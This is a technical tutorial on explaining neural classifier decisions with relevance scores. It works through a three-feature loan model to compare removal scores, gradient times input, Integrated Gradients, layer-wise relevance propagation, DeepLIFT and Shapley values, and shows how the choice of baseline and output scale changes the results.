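# Explaining a neural classifier's decision with relevance scores for features and feature combinations

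## What a relevance score measures and what must be fixed first

A relevance score is a signed number that measures how much one input feature, or a group of features taken together, contributed to a trained classifier's decision on a single case. The score is positive if the feature or group pushed the output towards the class in question and negative if it pushed the output away. Many papers call this score an "attribution". Banks use such scores to tell rejected applicants what counted against them, and engineers use them to check whether an image classifier responds to the object in a photograph or to the background.

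A neural classifier is a network of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training sets the weights. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. With only two classes, a single logit f is enough, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. Solving for f gives ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which is why the literature often calls the logit the log-odds.

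People cannot tell from a large network's weights why it made a decision. Most relevance scores are therefore a form of post-hoc explanation, which takes a trained network and one input and works out which parts of the input mattered. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an explanation as the features "that have contributed for a given example to produce a decision", where the features are things a person can interpret, such as pixels or words. They aim to characterise which inputs lead to which outputs, without trying to explain the network's inner workings.

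A network computes its output from all its inputs at once. To say how much one input contributed, we have to say what the output would have been without it. The trained network does not determine this, so the answer depends on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. They ask researchers to report them along with the scores.

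### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Take a lender whose model reads three yes/no features: a (the applicant has missed a payment), b (the applicant uses most of the available card credit) and c (the credit history is short). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The logit for "decline" is

f = −2 + a + 3ab + 1.5c

and the lender declines when f is above 0. High card use does nothing by itself here; it matters only together with a missed payment. A small network can compute this function exactly with three units between input and output, one each for a, c and max(0, a + b − 1), because the last of these equals ab whenever a and b are 0 or 1.

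The applicant has all three features, so the logit is f = −2 + 1 + 3 + 1.5 = 3.5, which gives a probability of 0.97, and the lender declines. Someone with none of the three features has a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12. This person is the baseline, the reference input that supplies values for any feature we treat as absent.

Once a baseline is chosen, the value function v(S) can be defined for any set S of features. It is the logit computed with the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest, minus the baseline's own logit. For S = {a, b}, the input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, which has a logit of 2, so v(ab) = 2 − (−2) = 4. The full list is v(a) = 1, v(b) = 0, v(c) = 1.5, v(ab) = 4, v(ac) = 2.5, v(bc) = 1.5 and v(abc) = 5.5. Some researchers skip the subtraction, which shifts every value by the same constant and does not change the differences between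 them.

Most methods aim for completeness, which requires all the scores for a case to add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, here 5.5. The scores are then in the units of the output, so one can say what share of the total a feature accounts for. But completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided. Scoring each feature by what it adds alone gives 1, 0 and 1.5, which add up to 2.5, 3 less than the total. That 3 is the pure interaction of a and b, the amount the pair adds beyond what a and b add separately: v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) = 4 − 1 − 0 = 3. Some methods divide it between a and b, and others report it as a score of the pair.

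### Which output to explain

Everything so far used the logit. Explaining the probability instead gives different scores for the loan model. On the logit scale, a short history adds 1.5 whatever else is in the file. On the probability scale, it adds 0.26 for someone with an otherwise clean file, but only 0.09 for someone with a missed payment and high card use, whose probability is already 0.88 and has little room to rise.

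Scores for combinations depend on whether the output is measured in logits or probabilities. In the logit formula, a and c do not interact. In probabilities, a alone adds 0.15, c alone adds 0.26, and the two together add 0.50, which gives an interaction of about 0.10. Subtracting the contributions of all single features and pairs also leaves a three-way term of about −0.26. Both terms come from the curve that maps the logit to the range from 0 to 1. An interaction found on the probability scale may therefore come from that curve rather than from anything the network learned.

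There are still reasons to want probabilities. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives arguments for both scales in logistic regression, where the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. The Shapley value is the amount a feature adds, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. On the log-odds scale, it has a simple formula that needs only the weights and the feature means. But people use the probability, and equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, find probabilities easier for non-technical colleagues to understand. An earlier version of that paper (2021) plots both scales side by side, and the order of the important features changes between them.

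*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measures how much the choice of scale matters in a large language model, which can be treated as a classifier that picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. For the same chosen token, Nguyen ranked the prompt's tokens by their relevance to its logit, its log-probability and its probability. Over 120 questions, the rank correlations between these orderings ran from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Part of the disagreement may be numerical error, since the scores on this model were also far from satisfying completeness. The orderings also differ because a token's probability, unlike its logit, depends on the logits of all the other tokens. That cause is absent in a two-class model such as the loan example, where the scales diverge only because the applicant is compared with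 a distant baseline along a curve.

With many classes, one can also explain the margin of one class over another, which is the difference between their logits. Adding the same amount to every class's logit changes no probability and no decision, but it changes the score of any feature responsible for it, so a feature can look relevant to "cat" when it raised "cat" and "dog" equally. Explaining the margin avoids this problem. Nguyen cites a 2022 result by Yin and Neubig, who found that explaining why a language model produced one token rather than another gives different and more readable scores than explaining the token alone. In the two-class case, the logit is already the margin of "decline" over "approve".

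For image classifiers, the choice between probabilities and logits also depends on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses probabilities for methods that build a heat map from a network's internal activation maps, because the probability reflects what distinguishes a class from the others. It uses logits for gradient-based methods. The difference between the two outputs shrank as the number of classes grew.

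Relevance scores can instead explain the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, and this helps with debugging. Chen, Lundberg and Lee took a mortality model and switched body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data, an error that also occurs in real databases. Scores for the model's output kept the same general shape as before, so the error would have been easy to miss. Scores for the loss revealed it among people who had died, but not among survivors, for whom the error made the predictions more confident. Explaining a loss requires knowing the true outcome, so it can't help an applicant on the day of the refusal.

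For a decision made at a threshold, the logit seems the sensible default. Any threshold on the probability has an equivalent threshold on the logit, and using the logit avoids the feature combinations that converting to a probability can introduce.

### What counts as one feature

A network receives a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel. Few people want separate scores for a pixel's colour components, so Montavon and colleagues add the three scores to get one per pixel. They also describe a coarser version, which separately sums the scores inside and outside the box around an object. The two sums show how much the classifier relies on the object and how much on its surroundings.

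In tables, features sometimes need to be grouped because one is calculated from the others. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) treat card balance, card limit and utilization as a single unit, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Replacing one of the three with a baseline's value while keeping the other two would produce a record that no applicant could have. Utilization also adds no information once balance and limit are known, however heavily the model relies on it. Grouping makes the explanation less precise, because a high score for the whole group does not show an applicant whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, which they would like to know.

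One also has to decide which inputs can receive a score. When a language model writes an answer, each new token depends on the user's question and on the tokens the model has already written. Nguyen found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total relevance and the question 25 percent. A reader looking for the important words in the question could easily conclude that they hardly mattered. Excluding the model's own tokens from scoring, while keeping them as inputs, also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking.

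### What it means for a feature to be absent

A network needs a value for every input, so one cannot just leave a feature out. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies the ways of filling in a missing feature's value by how much they use the distribution of the data.

The simplest option is a single reference input, as in the loan example. It takes little computation and is easy to state, but every relevance score then depends on which person or picture serves as the reference.

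Another option, interventional (or marginal) absence, averages over a reference group. For each person in the group, we compute the output using the applicant's values for the features in S and that person's values for all the others, then average the results. This breaks any link between the kept and replaced features, because it pairs the applicant's missed payment with the card use of people who may never have missed one.

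Conditional (or observational) absence preserves the correlations between features. It averages the output only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. If most people with missed payments also use their cards heavily, the average reflects that.

In the loan model, suppose we switch from one person to a population in which half the people have each feature, independently of the others. The average logit is then 0, so the amount to explain is the applicant's full logit of 3.5.

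| Features present | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, one clean applicant as baseline | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Probability, same baseline | 0.15 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Logit, half-and-half population as baseline | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The pure interaction of a and b falls from 3 to 2.75 − 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.75. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula for the interaction from a product term as the coefficient times each feature's distance from its baseline value, which here is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5. The missing part has moved into the single features. High card use alone scored 0 against a clean applicant but now scores 0.75, because half of the population has missed a payment. So the statement "these two features act mainly as a pair" is true against the clean applicant and mostly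 false against the population, even though the model and the applicant being explained are the same.

When the features are independent, as they are here, conditional and interventional absence give the same results. When features depend on each other, even the sign of the interaction can differ. For example, missed payments (a) and high card use (b) might always occur together, so that half the population has both and half has neither, while short history remains a coin toss. Under conditional absence, knowing a then determines b, so either feature alone adds 2. Both together also add 2, and the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 because the second feature is redundant. Under interventional absence, a alone adds 0.5, b alone adds 0 and the two together add 2, so the interaction is +1.5. Computing these interventional figures requires running the model on people who have missed a payment and have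 low card use, but this population contains no such people.

The standard objection to interventional absence is that the score depends on the network's output on impossible inputs, where nothing in training constrained it. The fault of conditional absence is that it can give relevance to a feature the model never reads. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a linear model of five-year mortality that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional scores gave body mass index zero relevance, while conditional scores gave it some because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs. This reduced the relevance given to the features the model did use.

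*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether a feature the model doesn't use should receive relevance for its indirect influence through other features. There is a serious case for the conditional approach, which can give such a feature relevance. A lender might remove a protected characteristic from the inputs while the remaining inputs still carry most of the information about it. An auditor looking for this wants the removed characteristic to receive relevance, but an applicant who wants to know what to change does not, because changing a feature the model doesn't use will not change the decision.

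Chen, Janizek and colleagues take this view, recommending interventional scores for explaining the model itself and conditional scores for using the model to learn about the world. They tested the first recommendation on data from the lending site LendingClub by resetting up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in the order of their scores. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with interventional scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is the change in output when that feature is reset to its mean, which is nearly what the test measured. They tested the second recommendation on real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores recovered more of the true genes, because the fitted model had picked only a few genes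 from each correlated cluster and the conditional scores spread the credit across the whole cluster. When the model was instead fitted to keep correlated genes together, it spread the credit itself, and so the interventional scores did too.

Practical considerations favour the interventional version. Chen, Lundberg and Lee point out that researchers agree on one way to estimate it from data but have many competing ways to estimate the conditional version. Neither version is causal in the everyday sense, because both ignore the effects features have on each other. If missing a payment leads people to rely on their cards, a real change in a would also change b. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that includes these effects, so that setting the features in S also affects everything downstream. This requires a causal graph of the features,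 which a lender would rarely have.

The choice of output and the choice of how to represent an absent feature also affect each other, because averaging logits and averaging probabilities give different results. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which half the comparison records have a logit of 0 and half have a logit of 4. The average logit is 2, but averaging the probabilities and converting the result back to a logit gives 1.05. A score "in log-odds" can therefore come from either calculation.

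Users' preferences are a poor guide to which definition of absence is right. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight definitions on credit, fraud and similar data, with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews. No definition reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions, but the choice of definition did affect how clear they found the scores and how confident they felt. They found scores against an all-zero reference confusing, with odds of a "clear" rating 0.57 times the average, while the odds for one of the population averages were 1.52 times the average. Conditional scores raised the odds of higher confidence by a factor of 1.58 over no explanation, with no gain in accuracy.

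### How the comparison group changes the scores

Interventional methods still require choosing which people to compare against. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a network on a US health survey to predict death within 15 years, and explained its output for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with everyone in the survey, his age and sex received much of the relevance, because many of those people are younger or female. With only older men as the comparison group, the relevance of sex vanished, the relevance of age shrank, and physical activity became much more important. An epidemiologist would probably find the second set of scores more useful, because the effects of age and sex on mortality are already well known.

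If we replace the clean baseline in the loan model with someone who has missed a payment but has low card use and a long history, the baseline logit is −1 and the difference to explain is 4.5. High card use accounts for 3 of this and short history for 1.5. The missed payment scores zero because the applicant and the baseline share it, even though the model has not changed and high card use still affects the logit only because of the missed payment.

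The same effect is easy to overlook in images. Many methods use an all-black image as the baseline. A black pixel then equals its own replacement, so it cannot receive any relevance, even when it is part of the object. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead used 1,000 random training images as baselines and averaged the resulting scores, the dark pixels regained a large share of the relevance. Averaging the scores is equivalent to using the average image as a single baseline if the model is linear, but generally not if it is a nonlinear network.

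In lending, the choice of comparison group can change the reason an applicant is given for being declined. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a declined applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a card utilization of 53 percent. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. Card utilization contributed most when the comparison group was narrowly passing applicants with a more similar delinquency history, whose average utilization was 27 percent. US law does not prescribe a single comparison group. Regulation B, which governs notices to declined applicants, and its official commentary describe comparisons both with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants.

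Relevance scores also depend on which records are sampled from the chosen group. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show two explanations of the same loan refusal, produced by the same software on the same model. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration; in the other, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. Each run drew its own sample of 100 background records, though the software's other random steps may also have contributed to the difference. Hwang and colleagues regard the background data as part of the definition of the quantity being estimated, so different backgrounds define different correct answers. On that view, more computing time brings each estimate closer to the correct answer for its own background but doesn't reduce the difference between those answers.

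*OperatorSHAP* (2026), on networks that model physical systems, concludes that one should always report the baseline with the scores. It also warns that zero is a bad stand-in for "absent" when a quantity such as density cannot be zero. Switching between a zero and a mean baseline made no meaningful difference to its test of whether the scores match the network's behaviour, so a good result on such a test does not show that the baseline is suitable.

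Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend forming comparison groups by important features that people cannot change, such as age and sex. This makes sense when advising a patient, but it would be a serious error when checking for discrimination, because comparing men only with men gives sex a relevance of zero however heavily the model relies on it.

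## Scoring single features

Once we have chosen the output, the features and the baseline, we can score each feature. The methods differ mainly in how they treat an effect that several features produce together, and in how many times they run the network. The loan example below uses the logit as the output and the clean applicant as the baseline, so a complete set of scores adds up to 5.5.

### Removing a feature, or keeping it alone

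The most direct score is the fall in the output when we remove feature i and keep everything else. If N is the set of all features, this is

removal score of i = v(N) − v(N without i).

The missed payment (a) scores 5.5 − 1.5 = 4, high card use (b) scores 5.5 − 2.5 = 3, and short history (c) scores 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. The scores add up to 8.5, which is 3 more than the original 5.5. Removing either a or b also removes their joint effect of 3, so that effect is counted in both scores. With images, researchers cover one patch at a time, a method called occlusion.

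Another way to score feature i is to add only that feature to the baseline, which gives v(i). In the earlier example, these scores are 1, 0 and 1.5, and they leave out the joint effect.

Removal overrates features that need each other, but it also underrates features that can replace each other. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output reaches its maximum of 1 when either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score 0 even though the output would be 0 if both were removed.

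Both methods take n + 1 runs of the network for n features. If a feature is removed by averaging over 100 reference people, nearly every run becomes 100 runs. Neither method satisfies completeness unless there are no joint effects or they happen to cancel.

Removing a feature is still the right way to find out what the decision would have been without it. Without the missed payment, the applicant's logit would be 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 and the lender would approve. The logit would be 0.5 without high card use and 2 without the short history, so the lender would still decline in either case. Keeping only one feature shows whether it is enough for the lender to decline, and here none of them is.

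### Gradient times input

The gradient is the list of slopes that describe how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that training also uses, computes all the slopes in one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are. Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives the score

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

Montavon and colleagues interpret this formula as a product of two conditions for relevance, that the feature is present in the input and that the model reacts to it. The formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero. With another baseline, the first factor becomes the feature's distance from that baseline.

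For our applicant, the slopes and the scores are both 4, 3 and 1.5. These scores match the removal scores because this network's output changes linearly as any one feature goes from 0 to 1 while the other two are present.

Larger networks are nonlinear, so the slope at a single point can be a misleading measure of a feature's relevance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the slope-based score at x = 2 is zero.

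Constants inside the network cause a separate error. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). When x is slightly above 10, the output is almost zero but the score of x is slightly above 10. The loan network has a smaller error of the same kind. Its unit max(0, a + b − 1) contains a constant of −1, which the output layer multiplies by 3, so the scores exceed 5.5 by 3.

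Montavon and colleagues show that gradient times input scores add up to the output in a network of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), if the network has no biases (constants added to each unit's weighted input). Most networks have biases, but the method is a reasonable first look when there are very many cases to score and a rough ordering is enough.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spots by averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, scores feature i as

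IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of all the slopes, each multiplied by its feature's distance x_i − x′_i. Integrating that rate gives f(x) − f(x′).

In the loan network, all three features equal α along this line, and the joint unit computes max(0, 2α − 1), so it is off for the first half of the line and on for the second. The slope for b is therefore 0 and then 3, which averages 1.5. The slope for a is 1 and then 4, which averages 2.5, and the slope for c is 1.5 throughout. The scores for a, b and c are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5.

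A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With a single point, at the input itself, the method reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of its exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding up the scores, which takes little computation, and using more points if the total is off.

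The line that Integrated Gradients follows runs through inputs that may not exist, such as half a missed payment, and the scores depend on what the network does there. Suppose the loan network computed the product ab as a − max(0, a − b) instead of max(0, a + b − 1). Both formulas give the right answer for every possible applicant. But a equals b along the line, so the new unit sits exactly at its kink, where standard software takes the slope to be 0. Integrated Gradients would then return 4, 0 and 1.5. High card use would lose its whole score, although no applicant's logit had changed. The method suits inputs that vary continuously, such as pixel brightness, better than yes/no columns.

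### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that starts with the output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Let z_jk be the contribution of unit j to unit k in the layer above, which is j's activation times the weight between them. The basic rule divides the relevance R_k of the upper unit in proportion to these contributions:

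R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j′ z_j′k) · R_k.

Each unit passes to the layer below as much relevance as it received, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current flowing through an electrical circuit.

Two neurons of the loan network are enough to show the steps. The hidden neuron computes h = max(0, a + b − 1), and the output neuron computes a + 3h + 1.5c − 2. The method normally starts from the logit, but starting from 5.5 makes its scores comparable with the other scores.

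1. The output neuron receives 1 from a, 3 from h and 1.5 from c. These already add up to 5.5, so their relevance is 1, 3 and 1.5.
2. The hidden neuron receives 1 from a and 1 from b, so each gets half of its 3.
3. Adding up the paths gives a 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, b 1.5 and c 1.5.

This calculation assigned no relevance to the biases. If biases receive relevance like any other input, the hidden neuron's contributions are 1, 1 and −1, and its relevance of 3 splits into 3 for a, 3 for b and −3 for the bias. The scores become 4, 3 and 1.5, the same as gradient times input. Anyone who reports such scores should therefore state how the biases were treated.

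The basic rule also breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into shares of 50 and −49. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k, with z_k = Σ_j′ z_j′k.

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 25 and −24.5, and half of the relevance disappears. In the loan network, the same ε gives scores of 2.39, 1.40 and 1.47, which add up to 5.26. High card use now ranks below short history only because its relevance passed through one more layer and lost a little there. The right size for ε depends on the scale of the activations. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε to 1 in the final layer of its tissue classifiers. Using 1 in both layers of the loan network would lose almost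 a third of the total relevance.

For image networks, Montavon and colleagues prefer rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. Their default passes relevance only to units that raised an activation in the layer above, which makes every score positive when the explained output is positive. If the heat map is too diffuse, they suggest a variant that also passes down negative relevance. They report that the epsilon rule has worked well for text.

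Each of these rules requires one forward and one backward pass. They suit large networks with thousands of inputs, provided there is a sensible rule for each kind of layer.

### Propagation rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain steps that the basic rule does not cover. In an attention step, each token's new representation is a weighted average over other tokens, with weights that are also computed from the tokens. The result is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, like ab in the loan model, so a propagation rule must specify how to divide relevance between them.

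According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), an early implementation by Ali and colleagues (2022) applied special rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks between them. The usual remedy for the activation function in those blocks is the identity rule, which passes all of a unit's relevance to its only input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for the attention step itself. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these rules to score tokens in models that combine text with other kinds of input.

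In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) also found that earlier rules gave no score to the positional encoding, so its share of the relevance was lost. A transformer needs this encoding because it has no built-in way to represent word order. In the simplest design, the encoding is a vector added to each token's own vector. Bakish and colleagues treat the token and its position as two inputs and apply the epsilon rule to their sum. If a token's vector contributes 0.6 to some entry and its position contributes 0.2, a relevance of 4 for that entry splits into about 3 for the token and 1 for the position.

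In tests that mask tokens in the order of their scores, the position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP. Combining position and token scores improved one accuracy measure by about 3 percent on multiple-choice questions, but only by about 0.5 percent on predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. The propagation rules conserve relevance, but the final step adds up only the positive parts, so the combined scores lose completeness and cannot be read as shares of the output.

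### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every unit's activation on the input with its activation on the baseline. For a unit with a single input, such as a ReLU applied to a weighted sum, the rescale rule replaces the slope with a ratio of differences, called a multiplier:

m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input).

For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. To score a feature, the method takes the product of the multipliers along each path from the feature to the output, adds these products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's distance from the baseline.

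Between the clean applicant and ours, the joint unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier, the ratio of output change to input change, is 1/2. High card use scores 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. The missed payment gets the same 1.5 plus its direct effect of 1, and short history gets 1.5. Completeness holds because each step accounts for the full change. The method takes one forward pass each for the input and the baseline, and one backward pass. Because the ratio covers the whole change, flat parts of the activation function do not distort the scores.

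The price of this shortcut is that the scores can depend on how the network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for all inputs:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, the rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it has "implementation invariance", meaning that networks computing the same function get the same scores. The rescale rule and relevance propagation lack this property. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), scores without it may reflect the network's architecture as well as the function it computes.

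Shrikumar and colleagues note a related fault in their rescale rule, which gives all the credit to one input when a network computes the smaller of two inputs by subtraction. Their second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately and shares the credit between the two inputs.

Many disagreements between these fast methods come from biases and baselines. In a ReLU network without biases and with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, basic relevance propagation and DeepLIFT's rescale rule give the same scores. This result is from Ancona and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey cite part of it, as does *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). Under these conditions, Integrated Gradients also gives the same scores, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. DeepLIFT is a good choice when a network has biases,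 the baseline matters, and there are too many cases for Integrated Gradients.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a feature's average contribution over all orders, comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint profit among players. Its formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets without i and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

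Three features can be added in six orders. The missed payment adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before high card use and 4 in the three where it comes after, for an average of 2.5. High card use adds 0 or 3, for an average of 1.5, and short history always adds 1.5. Completeness holds because the contributions within each order add up to 5.5, so the averages do too.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their widely used SHAP method on the Shapley value. They show that no other additive scores satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set as before. This result determines how to divide a given v(S), but not how to define absence.

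Not everyone has to accept the three conditions. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives the entire 1 to the smaller input, the only one with a nonzero slope. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set S, which takes 2^n runs: 8 for the loan model and over a million for a model with 20 features. If no effect in a model involves more than two features, 2n + 2 runs are enough, because each Shapley value then lies exactly halfway between the feature's removal score and its score alone, as it does in the loan model.

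### Estimating Shapley values

Sampling orders at random reduces the number of model runs. Each order takes n + 1 runs, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. For the missed payment, a single order is always off by 1.5, since it gives either 1 or 4. A hundred random orders reduce the typical error to 0.15. Running each order together with its reverse would remove the error in this model, because a comes before b in exactly one of the two.

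Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead treats the problem as a regression. It looks for scores φ_i that predict v(S) as well as possible by simple addition, minimising

Σ_S π(S) · [ v(S) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i ]², with π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The scores must also add up to v(N). With these particular weights, a regression over all sets returns the exact Shapley values. In practice, one samples some of the sets, and Lundberg and Lee found that this takes fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

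For the loan model, the six sets between "none" and "all" have equal weights, and the best fit gives scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The fit is poor. It is off by 1.5 on four of the six sets, including high card use alone, where it predicts 1.5 and the true value is 0. The scores are required to sum to v(N), so a correct total does not rule out errors of this size.

Sampling works for any model, including one that we can only query. It suits tables with tens of features. For a photograph with 10,000 pixels, even a single ordering of the pixels takes about 10,000 model runs, so we have to group the pixels or use a gradient-based method.

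### Exact values and provable bounds

Estimates of Shapley values do not come with a guarantee, and for a long time there were no exact values for large networks to compare them with. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper bounds that provably contain the Shapley value, and tightens them until they meet. It uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once.

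In the loan model, the algorithm scores the missed payment (a) by starting with all sets of the other two features, high card use (b) and short history (c). It finds that a contributes between 1 and 4 to these sets, which gives the first bounds. It then splits the sets by whether they contain b. The contribution of a is exactly 1 for the sets without b and exactly 4 for those with it. Each half has a weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value is 2.5. The algorithm saves work by not splitting on c, because c doesn't change a's contribution.

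On small problems, overhead makes the method of Boetius and colleagues slower than listing every set of features. Listing took 4 and 9 seconds on the two smallest tables they tried, while their method took 18 and 20 seconds. Listing ran out of memory beyond about 20 features, but their method found exact values for 25 features in a little over five minutes. For a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares, which has more than 10^19 possible sets, it took only 34 seconds because the output was the same for large numbers of sets.

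That last result is weak evidence about other networks with 64 features, because the worst case remains exponential. For a table with 60 features, the method quickly bounded the values to within 10 percent of the network's output but could not reach 1 percent, and on three other tables with fewer features it found no tight bounds. A single sampling run is also much faster than the exact method. The exact values are most useful for checking estimators and when a small difference between two scores matters.

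### What a single score does with a joint effect

| Method | a | b | c | Sum (target 5.5) | Cost for n features | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 | n + 1 runs | no |
| Keeping one alone | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | n + 1 runs | no |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1 forward and backward pass | only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases |
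| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | usually 20–300 gradient passes | yes, up to numerical error |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule, no share for biases | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1 forward and backward pass | yes, for the starting quantity |
| Relevance propagation, ε = 0.1 | 2.39 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 5.26 | 1 forward and backward pass | approximately |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | yes |
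| Shapley value, exact by listing | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2^n runs | yes |

Removing each feature in turn ranks them a, b, c, while keeping only one at a time ranks them c, a, b. The Shapley value puts a first and ties b with c, even though b (high card use) has no effect by itself and the effect of c (short history) doesn't depend on the other features. Every row uses the same network, and all the rankings are calculated correctly.

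A list of single-feature scores has no place for the 3 that a and b produce only together, so a method must count it for both features, leave it out, or divide it between them. Completeness rules out the first two options but doesn't make the division informative. An applicant who reads "1.5 and 1.5" cannot tell that lowering card use would reduce the logit by 3, while a longer history would reduce it by only 1.5. Subtracting the missed payment's Shapley value from the logit leaves 1, which suggests that the lender would decline even without the missed payment, when in fact the lender would approve.

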